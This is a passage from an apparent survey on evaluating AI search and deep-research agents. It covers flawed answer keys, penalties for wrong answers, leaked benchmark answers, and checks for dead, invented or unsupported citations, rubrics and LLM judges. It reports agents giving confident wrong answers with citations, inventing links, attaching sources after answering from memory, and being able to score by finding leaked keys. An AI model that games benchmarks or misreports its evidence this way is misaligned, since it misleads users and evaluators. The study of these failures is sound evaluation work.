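Other benchmarks have similar faults. Chen, Ma and colleagues removed 13 BrowseComp questions with ambiguous or multiple answers. One asked for the username of a story's author, but three usernames share the credit and the answer key lists only one. *Auditing Long-Term Memory Evaluation* (2026) examined 470 questions about past conversations and found one answer plainly wrong and seven borderline in the key. The wrong answer gives 15 weeks as the time between two events 81 days apart.

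A question about a number can have several defensible answers even when it seems precise. Chen, Bilal and colleagues gave 50 questions about figures in company filings to an agent that searched the open web. On 38 of them, the agent found the right company but reported a different figure from the answer key. For AIM ImmunoTech, the key gives a loss of $0.12 per share, while the agent found a loss of $30.92. Per-share figures can change this much when a company merges its shares into fewer, larger ones. In other cases, the company had later restated its accounts, or a financial website had defined the measure differently. GAIA reduces this problem by naming the source and often the date, as in a question about a standard "as reported by Wikipedia in 2020".

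Auditors can search for rival answers, but they can't prove that none exists. *CMASS* (2026), which sets out audit rules for search benchmarks, requires auditors to exclude each plausible candidate with a fact that shows which constraint it fails. Failing to find evidence for a candidate isn't enough. When a model gives a definite answer that differs from the answer key, Lee and colleagues have a person check whether it is also valid. This takes little effort and seems worth doing on any benchmark, though it will miss rival answers that no model gives.

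### Recent scores

In November 2026, *Bathys* listed BrowseComp scores of 84.7 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 84.4 for GPT-5.5, 84.3 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 83.4 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model. The list doesn't include the newest models, such as Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6 Astra. The top three scores are within 0.4 points of each other, or about five questions. That is fewer than the eight answer keys questioned in the paper, so the order of the three means very little.

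The same models do much worse on the Korean questions, where GPT-5.5 scored 45.67 percent and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 30.00 percent. Lee and colleagues suggest that the models struggle with Korean websites and lose track of constraints. Some of the drop may also come from the researchers' limit of ten searches per question, since Zeng and colleagues found that GLM-4.5 made about 75 tool calls to find an answer on BrowseComp.

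GAIA scores are harder to compare because researchers use different parts of the benchmark. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 had the best score on the 165 public questions, at 64.8 percent. Zhao and colleagues removed the questions that need images or files, and Gemini 3 Flash answered 89.0 percent of the rest correctly in one attempt. When GAIA came out, people scored 92 percent on the full benchmark and GPT-4 with plugins scored 15 percent.

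A score also depends on the search tool. GPT-5 correctly answered 55.90 percent of BrowseComp-Plus questions with BM25, which matches keywords, and 70.12 percent with a method that compares meanings. When an agent searches the live web, nobody outside the search company can see how the results are chosen, so a higher score could come from a better model or a better search engine.

### Wrong answers and honest non-answers

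Chen, Bilal and colleagues also gave 100 BrowseComp-Plus questions to GPT-5-mini with live web search and examined the 63 responses that failed, all of which scored zero. In 33 of them, the agent said that it couldn't find an answer. For example, it reported finding nobody who fitted every part of one question about a person. In the other 30 responses, it named the wrong person or thing and cited a source. When one question asked for a birth name, the agent named the singer Amaarae, but the answer key gave Emmanuel Kwesi Danso Arthur Junior.

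Someone who gets no answer knows that the question is still open, while someone who gets a wrong name with a citation may act on it. The wrong names typically matched some of the clues, which makes them more convincing. *FALCA* (Dou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent can reach such an answer by settling on an early candidate, collecting evidence for it and rarely looking for evidence against it.

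A benchmark can distinguish the two by deducting points for wrong answers. In the table below, agent A has the results just described and agent B is an invented agent that always answers:

| | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score without penalty | Score with 1 point off per wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent A** | 37 | 30 | 33 | 37 | 7 |
| **Agent B** | 40 | 60 | 0 | 40 | −20 |

B scores higher than A when wrong answers carry no penalty, but a small penalty is enough to reverse the order. If each right answer earns one point and each wrong answer loses λ points, A scores 37 − 30λ and B scores 40 − 60λ, so A scores higher whenever λ is more than 0.1. Even a user who minds a wrong answer only a fifth as much as they value a right one should prefer A.

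The penalty also determines when an agent should answer. An agent with probability p of being right earns an average of p − λ(1 − p) points by answering and zero by declining. It should therefore answer only when p is greater than λ/(1 + λ), which is 50 percent for a penalty of 1 and 75 percent for a penalty of 3. Without a penalty, any guess that might be right is worth making. Most of these benchmarks have no penalty, so they give developers a reason to build agents that never decline.

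BrowseComp also asks the agent how confident it is and reports the calibration error, which measures how far the stated confidence is from accuracy. On BrowseComp-Plus, gpt-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 had similar accuracy with the better search method, at 35.42 and 36.14 percent, but their calibration errors were 54.67 and 12.79 percent. The low accuracy of gpt-4.1 suggests that its larger error came from overconfidence. Even good calibration doesn't always help users decide which answers to trust. For example, an agent that is right 36 percent of the time and always states a confidence of 36 percent has no calibration error, but it gives its right and wrong answers the same confidence.

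Scoring an answer as right or wrong also works badly for lists. Dou and colleagues use F1 scores for DeepSearchQA and WideSearch, two benchmarks where agents gather information from many sources. F1 combines the precision and recall of the answer itself: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). If an answer key has ten items and an agent lists eight, six of them correct, exact-match scoring gives the agent zero, while F1 gives it 0.67, based on a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.6.

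### Right answers without the evidence

An agent can also give the right answer without finding any evidence for it. The simplest test is to take away the documents and ask the model to answer from its own knowledge. Chen, Bilal and colleagues did this with GPT-5-mini:

| Questions | Right from memory (%) | Right with retrieval (%) |
|---|---|---|
| **KILT-HotpotQA**, based on Wikipedia | 67 | 86 |
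| **BrowseComp-Plus** | 0 | 79 |
| **Company filings**, comparisons | 6 | 63 |

A score of 86 percent on the Wikipedia questions is weak evidence of an agent's ability to search, because the model could already answer most of them from memory. This model's BrowseComp-Plus score can't come from memory, but newer models might answer more of the questions that way, because BrowseComp's questions and answers have been public since 2025.

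A guess also has a fair chance of being right on the comparison questions, because they name several companies and ask which had, say, the highest revenue. The system answered 17 of the 50 correctly without retrieving all the evidence, and in 5 of those cases the retrieved text didn't mention the correct company. Guessing is much less likely to work on BrowseComp, where the answer could be almost any name.

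Agents with web access can also find the answer key. Mialon and colleagues kept the answers to 300 of GAIA's questions private for this kind of reason, but the answers to the other 166 are public, including those used by the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*. In its own tests, *Bathys* blocked all of Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks, and filtered out pages that named the benchmark, repeated most of the question or revealed the answer. Such a filter catches obvious copies but could miss a paraphrase on a blog. Most of the scores *Bathys* gives for rival systems come from other reports, which may have used different filters or none.

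A fixed collection keeps an agent away from leaked answer keys on the live web, provided the collection contains no copy of the key. It can't prevent the model from remembering an answer, but it makes this easier to detect. An evaluator can look for runs in which the agent answered correctly without retrieving a page that contains the answer. Chen, Bilal and colleagues found that their system answered 34 of 100 Wikipedia questions correctly with incomplete evidence. For 26 of them, the answer appeared in the retrieved text, so the system could have read it there without following every step. For the other 8, the answer was not in the retrieved text, and they concluded that the model had supplied it from memory.

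On the live web, a record of the pages an agent visited serves a similar purpose. It can show that the agent visited a leaked answer key or answered without opening any relevant page. The record needs to include the text as the agent saw it, because pages change. Someone also has to read that text before calling an answer unsupported, since the agent may have found good evidence on a page that isn't on the evaluator's list.

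## Checking whether citations exist and support the claims

Readers can check a research report written by an agent by opening the pages it cites, but few will check every citation. A deep research agent, which searches many sources and writes a long report, may cite more than a hundred pages. Evaluators therefore automate checking whether each source exists and whether it supports the claim attached to it.

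### Dead links and invented links

A link that doesn't open may point to a real page that has since disappeared, or the model may have made up the address. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tell the two apart with a web archive:

1. A program requests the page. The link counts as dead if the server returns an error or the connection fails. The exception is error 403, "access refused", which academic publishers often send to automated visitors even though the page is there.
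2. For each dead link, the program searches the Wayback Machine, a public archive of the web, for a saved copy from any date.
3. If there is a copy, the page was once real. If there is none, Rao and colleagues count the link as invented.

They tested reports that ten AI systems had written for DeepResearch Bench, a benchmark of 100 research tasks. Depending on the system, 3 to 13 percent of the links were invented and 5 to 18 percent were dead for either reason. (The paper gives the total as 53,090 links, but the counts for the ten systems add up to 23,269. The larger figure probably includes systems that the analysis left out.) Six of the ten show the spread:

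| System | Links | Dead (%) | Invented (%) | Once real (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 18.5 | 13.3 | 5.2 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 10.1 | 3.5 | 6.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5 | 3.2 | 5.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9 | 4.8 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8 | 8.8 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 with search | 336 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 0.0 |

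About two thirds of OpenAI Deep Research's dead links had once worked, as one would expect if the agent found pages through a slightly outdated search index. None of GPT-4o's dead links appeared in the archive, so the model may have generated those addresses from memory.

Rao and colleagues also report that deep research agents invent 10.7 percent of their links, compared with 4.8 percent for models that only have a search tool. But they tested only two such agents, and nearly three quarters of the links came from Gemini's. OpenAI's agent invented a smaller share than most of the models with search, so the comparison mostly reflects one product.

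The archive is incomplete, so a real page that disappeared before anyone archived it counts as invented. The reports dated from spring 2025, so some pages may have vanished before the test. The opposite error occurs when the archive holds an error page saved from an invented address, which then counts as once real. Rao and colleagues call their figures a lower bound, mainly because they left out links with an unclear status, but they also acknowledge the archive's gaps, which mean that some of the "invented" links may have been real.

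Models can fix most of these links when they can check them. Rao and colleagues turned their test into a tool that models can call, and had three models use it while answering 435 questions from experts. The reported share of dead links fell from 16.0 to 0.6 percent for GPT-5.1, from 6.1 to 0.1 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9 to 0.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The detailed results are a little worse, because another 1.8 percent of GPT-5.1's links were classed as probably invented and the tool couldn't determine the status of 10 to 20 percent of each model's links. When Rao and colleagues opened a sample of 600 such links in a real browser, 11 percent were dead, which would add one or two dead links per hundred.

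The tool helps only if the model acts on its results. The small model GPT-5-nano kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged, and 7.5 percent of its final links were still dead after up to 14 rounds of correction. The tool also doesn't check whether a replacement page supports the sentence citing it, so a model could pass its check by citing any page that opens.

### When the checker reads the reference wrongly

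Reference lists often cite books and papers without a link, so a program has to extract the title, authors and identifier before it can look them up. Mistakes in extraction can make a real reference look fabricated. In January 2026, a preprint reported that 17.0 percent of the citations in 50 survey papers on language models led to no identifiable publication. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) withdrew that figure in November. A new audit of the same papers found 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14 percent.

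The first audit read the references from PDF files. The conversion to text often lost the space after an identifier, so the program looked up the identifier with the next words attached and reported a broken reference. It also mistook fragments of tables and captions for references. The new audit read the bibliographies from the papers' source files and traced all 939 citations that the old program had flagged. At least 652 led to exactly the work cited, 208 corresponded to no reference, and none was a fabrication. The old program also missed all 13 real fabrications. Nine were in the 16 papers, out of 50, from which it had extracted nothing, and it did not flag the other four.

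Most of the real fabrications would also get past a more careful program. Nine of the 13 are what İlter calls chimeric references, which combine parts of real publications into one that doesn't exist. For example, one survey cites the paper *Self-Refine* with its correct identifier, but with invented authors and "with GPT-4" added to the title. A program that only follows the identifier finds a real paper and confirms the reference. Even an automated comparison of author names flagged only two of the nine, and İlter found the rest by reading the entries. (İlter made the final decisions alone, with help from an AI assistant, so a second reader might arrive at a slightly different number. It would still be nowhere near 17 percent.)

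Failed lookups cause similar errors. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) audited the citations of agents answering open questions in biomedicine, and its first pass counted a record as missing whenever the database was too busy to respond. This inflated the number of apparent fabrications more than tenfold. After correction, only about 35 of 4,863 identifiers, or 0.7 percent, matched no record. A checker should therefore have a separate category for references it couldn't check.

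Auditors also have to decide how wrong a reference must be to count as fabricated. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) treats a real work with the wrong year as an error, but a real title with another real work's authors as a fabrication. İlter counted four references with a changed title or author name as errors because the intended work was still recognisable. Counting them as fabrications would raise the fabrication rate from 0.14 to 0.19 percent. The choice matters more in a collection with many damaged references. In a hand-checked sample from *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, the automatic verifier's results matched human labels for only 46 percent of citations, partly because it couldn't distinguish a work that doesn't exist from one its databases didn't cover. The study therefore used a language model with web search to check the 31,980 citations that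 the verifier had failed to confirm.

### Pairing claims with sources

A source may exist but contain nothing about the claim it is cited for. Checking support takes four steps, and evaluators' choices at each step affect the score.

**Splitting the answer into claims.** A sentence can contain several claims, and a source may support only some of them. In a test of search systems, one system was asked how Taylor Swift's age affects her relationships. It answered that her relationship with John Mayer, who was 11 years older, suffered from the age difference and his reputation as a playboy, and that she felt taken advantage of. The cited passage mentions the age gap and the reputation but not how she felt. Graders who judge whole sentences can call this partial support. Graders who check each claim separately would pass some and fail others.

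**Pairing each claim with its source.** *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. Other researchers apply it only to the sentence that contains it. If a paragraph has four sentences and one citation at the end, the first rule requires the cited page to support all four sentences, which gives four pairs to check. The second rule gives one pair and leaves three sentences without a source. Writers use citations in both ways, so either rule will sometimes be unfair. A program can also extract the claim incorrectly. In Jeong's audit, about 11 percent of the extracted claims were at first only fragments of references, and the judge marked them as unsupported because they contained no claim to assess.

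A citation checker can miss evidence if the page is behind a paywall or the evidence comes late in a long text. Onweller and colleagues give their relevance judge only the first 5,000 characters of a page. Jeong's judge read titles and abstracts, so it could have missed evidence in the body of a paper. But when Jeong repeated the check on 149 citations with the full text, 16.1 percent lacked support, about the same share as before.

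To check whether a citation supports a claim, a person or an LLM judge compares the claim with the cited text. The verdict can be yes or no, or it can allow for partial support. It should depend only on the source, so a citation still passes if the source is wrong and the answer repeats its mistake.

### Citation precision and recall

Citation precision is the share of citations that support the sentence they are attached to. Citation recall is the share of sentences that have a supporting citation. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) uses versions of both that give half credit for partial support. TREC is a long-running series of search evaluations organised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Its RAG track tests retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system finds passages and writes an answer from them.

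In their example, an answer has three sentences. The first scores 0.5 because the passage it cites partly supports it. The second scores 1 because the passage it cites fully supports it. The third has no citation.

- Precision = (0.5 + 1) / 2 citations = 0.75
- Recall = (0.5 + 1) / 3 sentences = 0.5

An uncited sentence lowers recall but leaves precision unchanged, so a system can keep its precision high by citing only when the evidence is obvious. One TREC entry that used GPT-4o had a precision of 0.698 and a recall of 0.445, which implies that it left more than a third of its sentences uncited. Another entry scored 0.793 on both because it cited a passage for every sentence. Reporting precision alone would greatly understate the gap between these two systems.

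Precision should also fall when an answer includes irrelevant citations. In TREC 2024 it couldn't, because the assessors had time to judge only the first passage cited for each sentence, although systems could cite up to 20. A system could have added 19 irrelevant passages after a good one without lowering its precision.

Recall also has a weakness, because it counts sentences that don't need a source. A closing sentence that sums up the previous ones counts as unsupported if it has no citation. A system can raise its recall by adding citations to such sentences, which does little for the reader.

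### FACT and the reward for length

Du, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepResearch Bench*, check citations with a method called FACT. (A separate method, RACE, grades the quality of the report.) An LLM judge extracts each statement that has a link and merges statements that report the same fact from the same page. A program then fetches the page, and the judge decides whether it supports the statement, yes or no. FACT produces two numbers:

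- **Citation accuracy** is the share of statement–link pairs that pass, calculated for each report and then averaged. A report with no citations scores zero.
- **Effective citations** is the average number of pairs per report that pass.

Citation accuracy is a form of precision. FACT has no recall, since it never looks at statements without a link. The number of effective citations is supposed to measure how much well-sourced information a report contains, but it has no denominator, so unsupported citations cost nothing. Dividing it by the accuracy gives a rough estimate of how many citations a report contains in total, and so of how many fail:

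| System | Citation accuracy (%) | Effective citations | Failed citations (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 81.44 | 111.21 | 25 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 77.96 | 40.79 | 12 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 93.68 | 32.48 | 2 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 90.24 | 31.26 | 3 |
| Grok Deeper Search | 83.59 | 8.15 | 2 |

Gemini's agent has by far the most effective citations and the most failed ones. If its reports were twice as long and equally accurate, it would score about 222 effective citations, and the reader would have about 50 failed ones to find. An agent can also raise its score by citing three pages for one fact, because FACT merges duplicates only when they share a link. A long list of minor facts also scores higher than a short answer to the question.

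A later system did well on both measures. *AgentDisCo* (Jin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports 89.88 effective citations and an accuracy of 93.56 percent for its agent with Claude Opus 4.6, so long reports can still have accurate citations.

Du and colleagues compared their judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with human verdicts on 100 pairs. It matched 96 percent of the human "support" verdicts and 92 percent of the "not support" verdicts. Its false-negative rate was therefore 4 percent and its false-positive rate 8 percent, using the terms defined earlier for tests. Correcting for both raises Gemini Deep Research's accuracy only from 81.4 to about 83.5 percent. A sample of 100 gives imprecise error rates, but on these figures the judge is a minor source of error.

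How an evaluator treats dead links can matter more. Suppose a report has 100 citations. Thirteen are invented, and 70 of the other 87 support their claims. Counting the invented ones as failures gives an accuracy of 70 percent, while leaving them out gives about 80 percent. Rao and colleagues warn that support scores will be too high if evaluators assume that every link works.

### Working links with unsupported claims

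Onweller and colleagues checked separately whether each link works, whether the page is on the right topic and whether it supports the claim. For all eleven closed models they tested, at least 94 percent of links worked and at least 80 percent of the cited pages were relevant. But the share of claims supported by the cited pages ranged from 38.9 percent for GPT-5 Mini to 76.8 percent for Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5.4 had no dead links, but its sources supported only 47.7 percent of its claims.

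These scores are much lower than the ones from FACT, although the models are newer and many of the questions come from the same benchmark. The rules probably explain part of the difference. Onweller and colleagues fail a claim when the judge is uncertain, and they require a citation to support all the uncited sentences before it. If their support judge also saw only the first 5,000 characters of each page, it would have missed evidence further down. (The sample may be smaller than it seems, too. They describe 130 questions, but the share of questions on which each model produced a cited report is always a whole number of thirtieths, which suggests 30 questions per model.)

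They also varied how much the agents could search. As the limit rose from 2 to 150 tool calls, the share of supported claims fell from 79 to 17 percent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Scores for working links and relevance stayed above 92 percent throughout, so testing only the links would not reveal the decline. Onweller and colleagues think the models mix up their sources when they have to combine too many. That is plausible, but an agent with more material may also write more sentences that draw on several pages, and a check against one page at a time will fail those sentences even when they are correct.

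### OpenBioRQ's audit of biomedical citations

Jeong's audit shows the same gap in a field where a wrong citation can do harm. In one example, a model reported that a vaccine was about 91 percent effective against symptomatic COVID-19. The figure was roughly right and the text named the right trial, but the identifier it cited belonged to an eye study with no mention of a vaccine.

The audit covers 4,649 citations from three models that led to real papers. An LLM judge, GLM-5.1, decided whether each paper supported its claim fully, partly or not at all. Jeong calls a citation with no support a "wrong-paper" citation, which covers papers on the right subject as well as complete mismatches. Claude Opus 4.7 then repeated the check as a second judge:

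| Model | Citations | Supports (%) | Partly supports (%) | Wrong paper (%) | Wrong paper, second judge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 3,342 | 41.2 | 45.8 | 13.1 | 7.6 |
| Qwen3.6 | 1,210 | 29.8 | 49.9 | 20.2 | 13.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 97 | 4.1 | 39.2 | 56.7 | 64.9 |
| **All** | 4,649 | 37.4 | 46.7 | 15.9 | 10.6 |

The overall figures mostly reflect DeepSeek-V4, which supplied 72 percent of the citations. If each model counted equally, the wrong-paper rate would be 30 percent, though this would give a lot of weight to GLM-5.1's 97 citations.

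Partial support is the largest category, so the score depends heavily on how much credit it gets. If only full support counts, 37 percent of the citations pass. Giving partial support half credit, as in TREC, raises the score to 61 percent, and full credit raises it to 84 percent. Reports on the same agents could therefore differ this much in the share of citations they list as supported. FACT's judge gives a yes-or-no verdict, so it has to count each partly supported claim as either supported or unsupported, and the score doesn't show which.

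The two judges rank the models in the same order but give different rates, and it isn't clear which rate is closer to the truth. A preliminary check by a person without medical training flagged fewer wrong papers than the judges did. Jeong therefore rightly treats the 15.9 percent figure as dependent on the judge until medical experts have reviewed a sample.

Reference answers can have the same fault. Jeong had a language model write an answer to each question as background for drafting the grading criteria. Nearly all of the citations in these answers led to real papers, but Jeong checked roughly 360 of them and found that about 74 percent did not support their claims. An evaluator who used these answers as an answer key would have rewarded agents for copying the mistakes.

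### How far judges agree

The largest comparison of human and LLM judges here comes from TREC 2024. Human assessors and GPT-4o each judged how well the first citation in each sentence supported it, covering almost 11,000 sentence-citation pairs from 45 systems' answers to 36 queries. On the 22 queries where the assessors did not see GPT-4o's labels, they chose the same label as GPT-4o (full, partial or no support) for 56 percent of the pairs.

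For the other 14 queries, the assessors saw GPT-4o's label first, and agreement rose to 72 percent. Some of that increase probably comes from assessors accepting a label they would not have chosen themselves, so it is not evidence that the model had become more accurate.

People and GPT-4o agreed much more closely on the ranking of systems. Kendall's τ between the two rankings was above 0.79, so they put roughly nine in ten pairs of systems in the same order. The rankings can be this similar because many of the disagreements about individual citations go in the same direction. On the 22 queries, people gave "no support" to 35 percent of the citations and GPT-4o to 18 percent. With half credit for partial support, the same citations earn an average of 0.53 from people and 0.64 from GPT-4o. A judge that is too generous to every system by a similar amount still ranks them well, but it is much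 less useful to a reader who wants to know whether a particular sentence has support.

Thakur and colleagues then had another person judge 537 of the disagreements afresh. Where the original assessors had worked unaided, this person agreed with GPT-4o in 51 percent of cases, agreed with the assessor in 31 percent, and chose a label neither had given in the rest. The assessors had often missed evidence in the middle or at the end of a passage, and sometimes seem to have relied on what they already knew. GPT-4o also made mistakes, such as overlooking the end of a sentence or labeling a passage as partial support when it only shared the sentence's theme.

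The paper concludes that LLM judges can be a reliable alternative to people. The evidence is weaker than that suggests, because it rests on a single third reader, who sided with GPT-4o in only half of the disputed cases. The evidence does show that one person's verdict isn't a reliable standard. When a model and a person often disagree, the cause may be the model's errors, the person's errors or sentences that careful readers judge differently.

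Newer studies have compared more judges, though not always against human labels. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) tests eight LLM judges on 624 pairs of claims and citations. Some claims are deliberately wrong, such as one that cites a calculus textbook for the statement that a Taylor series is a finite sum. The textbook is relevant, so only the check for support can catch the error. However, the labels treated as correct for relevance and support come from a council of six other LLM judges. A judge's score therefore measures how well it agrees with other models, and a cheap judge that shares their mistakes will look as good as an expensive one.

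Model judges may share mistakes. In the TREC study, Llama 3.1 agreed with GPT-4o far more often than with the human assessors on the disputed pairs. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) argues that a jury of models doesn't solve the problem, because each model has its own threshold for support and averaging the thresholds doesn't identify the right one. It recommends measuring judges against labels already known to be correct. People still have to read sources carefully, but only for a sample. The judge's error rates on that sample can then be used to correct its figures for the rest, as was done for FACT.

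### What a supported citation leaves open

A cited page can support a claim and still be wrong or a poor authority. The evaluation that Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026) describe in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* includes checking each sentence against its source. One document they show as relevant to a question about sport and society contains an advertisement for an essay-writing company. An answer that accurately repeated the document's opinions would count as fully supported. Rao and colleagues told GPT-5.1 to answer experts' questions with academic or scholarly sources, yet 18.2 percent of the links they collected from its searches led to the discussion site Reddit. According to the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), no current benchmark checks the whole chain from claim to citation to passage to the reliability of the source.

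A source can also be sound but too weak for the claim. If a report states that a drug lowers blood pressure and cites a study of six patients, a judge may well pass the citation because the study contains that result. NIST's *Building Evaluation Probes into Agentic AI* describes a separate check for this, called sufficiency, which tests whether the source provides as much evidence as the claim requires. Another of its checks, completeness, tests whether the text conveys the source's full message. It would catch a report that quoted a study on a drug's benefits but left out the side effects the study found.

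Completeness in this sense applies to one source at a time. A report can summarise five favourable studies fairly, omit the ten that found no effect, and still pass every citation check. To find the omission, a checker needs to know the field or have a list of what a good answer should contain.

This kind of selection is more likely when the agent writes the claim first and then looks for a page that agrees with it. Rao and colleagues cite an analysis which found that for up to 57 percent of the citations in retrieval-based answers, the model had answered from memory and attached a matching document afterwards. Readers can still use such a citation to verify the claim, but it doesn't show where the claim came from, and an agent that searches for agreement may never see the evidence against it. The finished report doesn't show whether the agent found the source before or after writing the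 claim. As with short answers, a log of what the agent read can help to show this, although a model can also ignore a page it has opened.

Finally, the evidence may not stay available. Rao and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center study that found a quarter of web pages from 2013 to 2023 had disappeared. Jin and colleagues use FACT for their results on DeepResearch Bench but left it out of their own benchmark, because the same report would score lower each year as its sources vanished. A page can also stay online but change, so that it no longer supports a claim it once did, or now supports one it didn't. An evaluator can avoid both problems by judging the text saved in the agent's log, but a reader who has only the link can check only the current page, if it still exists.

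## Grading the coverage and quality of research reports

A report can pass every citation check and still barely address the user's main question. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes one about computational chemistry. The user wanted to simulate an external electric field around a catalyst with the program Gaussian but didn't know which way the molecule would face, so the hard part was choosing the direction of the field. The report, about 12,000 tokens long, discussed Gaussian's commands for electric fields at length, along with a second program and other general topics, but spent only a few sentences on the direction. Human graders gave it an overall score of 5.87, while an LLM judge gave it 9.26.

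Citation checks can't detect missing content, because every sentence in an incomplete report may be correct. To find what is missing, a checker needs a list of what the report should cover, and someone has to decide what goes on that list.

### Nuggets

The simplest list consists of nuggets, each of which is one fact that a good answer should contain. TREC introduced the method in 2003, when human assessors did all the work. Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *The Great Nugget Recall*, describe how the 2024 RAG track automated it with GPT-4o:

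1. A model or an assessor picks out the passages in the collection that relate to the question.
2. GPT-4o works through these passages and keeps a running list of up to 30 nuggets of at most 12 words each, with the most important first.
3. It labels each nugget "vital" if a good answer must contain it, or "okay" if it is worthwhile but not essential. The top 20 stay on the list.
4. For each answer, it decides whether the answer contains each nugget fully, partly or not at all. The wording doesn't have to match.

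One of the questions, from the logs of the search engine Bing, asks how African rulers contributed to the triangular trade. A system using GPT-4o answered that they captured people inland and sold them to European traders on the coast, and that their involvement was crucial to the trade's success. Pradeep and colleagues show how five of the nuggets compare with this answer:

| Nugget (African rulers …) | Label | In the answer? |
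|---|---|---|
| captured people and sold them to Europeans | vital | fully |
| waged wars to capture more people | vital | no |
| exchanged slaves for firearms | vital | partly |
| were crucial to the scale of the trade | vital | fully |
| increased slavery within Africa through the trade | okay | partly |

The main score counts only vital nuggets and gives no credit for partial matches, so the answer scores 2/4, or 50 percent, on these five nuggets. Counting all five gives 2/5, or 40 percent. Giving half credit for partial matches would raise these scores to 62.5 and 60 percent.

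The score also depends heavily on the list. For the same question, the paper shows five nuggets from a version that an assessor had edited. The answer contains the only vital one and none of the four optional ones, three of which are about rulers selling war captives, criminals and debtors. It would score 100 percent on the vital nuggets and 20 percent on all five. (Both sets of five are samples from longer lists, so the full scores would differ less.)

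Pradeep and colleagues tested the automatic scores against human scores for 45 sets of system answers to 56 questions. For 36 questions, assessors edited a list of nuggets (facts a good answer should contain) drafted by GPT-4o, then matched the nuggets to the answers by hand. Kendall's τ between the human and automatic rankings was 0.887, which means the rankings put about 94 percent of the pairs of systems in the same order. For the other 20 questions, assessors wrote the nuggets from scratch, and τ fell to 0.727, or about 86 percent of pairs. Part of that drop comes from the smaller number of questions.

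Agreement is much weaker on individual questions. With the edited nuggets, the average τ for a single question was 0.49, so people and GPT-4o disagreed about roughly one pair of answers in four. Automatic nuggets are therefore good enough to rank systems over many questions, but not reliable enough to diagnose why one answer failed. The figure rose to 0.66 when people edited the list and GPT-4o only did the matching. This division of labour seems sensible because the list needs writing only once, while the matching has to be repeated for every answer. Editing a list took an assessor about an hour, and writing one took two and a half.

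GPT-4o was stricter than the human assessors. On the edited lists, it marked 27.2 percent of the nuggets as fully present, while the assessors marked 35.6 percent, and it gave far more "partly" labels. If partial matches earn half credit, the gap shrinks from 8.4 points to about 2, so most of it comes from the rule that they earn none. GPT-4o had been more generous than people on citations, so an evaluator can't assume that a judge that is stricter than people on one task will be stricter on another.

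A nugget score measures only recall. It never falls when an answer gets longer, so a system can raise it by including everything it found. TREC limits this by capping answers at 400 words, but deep research reports usually have no cap. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) studies a benchmark of 100 computer science questions that also measures answer relevance, the share of paragraphs that address the question. If a report covers nine of ten expected points but only 12 of its 40 paragraphs are relevant, it scores 90 percent for recall and 30 percent for relevance. The benchmark's designers added the relevance measure after noticing that deep research systems strayed off topic more often than they made things up.

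### Rubrics and who writes them

A rubric can include criteria other than facts, such as whether a report compares two options on the same terms or recommends one of them. People wrote all the criteria in *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark with 101 requests, many on everyday subjects, and 2,593 criteria. The work took more than 2,800 hours. One person drafted each request and its rubric, a second revised them with the first, and a third reviewed the result. The paper calls these people experts, meaning that they had a strong STEM background and were good at designing tasks. They worked on familiar subjects but weren't necessarily specialists in them.

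Each criterion has a weight from −5 to 5. Weights of 4 and 5 mark mandatory requirements, lower positive weights mark optional extras, and negative weights penalise errors or digressions. Many criteria are implicit, covering points that the request doesn't mention but a well-informed reader would expect, such as side effects in an explanation of a medical treatment.

*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes a common way to combine such weights, which is to add up the weights of all the criteria that apply and divide by the total of the positive weights. Suppose the rubric for the medical request has three positive criteria, for explaining how the treatment works (weight 5), mentioning side effects (4) and mentioning the cost (2), and a penalty of −3 for a false claim about who can take it. A report that leaves out the side effects and makes the false claim scores (5 + 2 − 3)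 / 11, or 36 percent. Without the false claim it would score 64 percent, even though it still lacks a mandatory point. FrontierCode instead reduces the score for code to zero if one blocker fails, which would often be the better rule for a medical report.

DeepResearch Bench II takes its criteria from articles that experts have published. The Meituan LongCat Team's *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) describes it as having 132 tasks and 9,430 criteria, which cover recall of information, analysis and presentation. An article shows what someone who knew the subject chose to include, which may be more reliable than asking a person to imagine a good answer. But it is one author's selection, so a report that answers the question another way will lose points for every detail it had no reason to mention. An agent that finds the article online could also do well by copying it.

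Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *DRBench Pro*, use no expert at this stage and build each rubric from Wikipedia:

1. They choose a root article, such as the one on the television producer Lew Grade, and follow its links to at most three steps away. Claude Opus 4.8 selects which links to keep. The result is a tree in which each link is a relation between two subjects.
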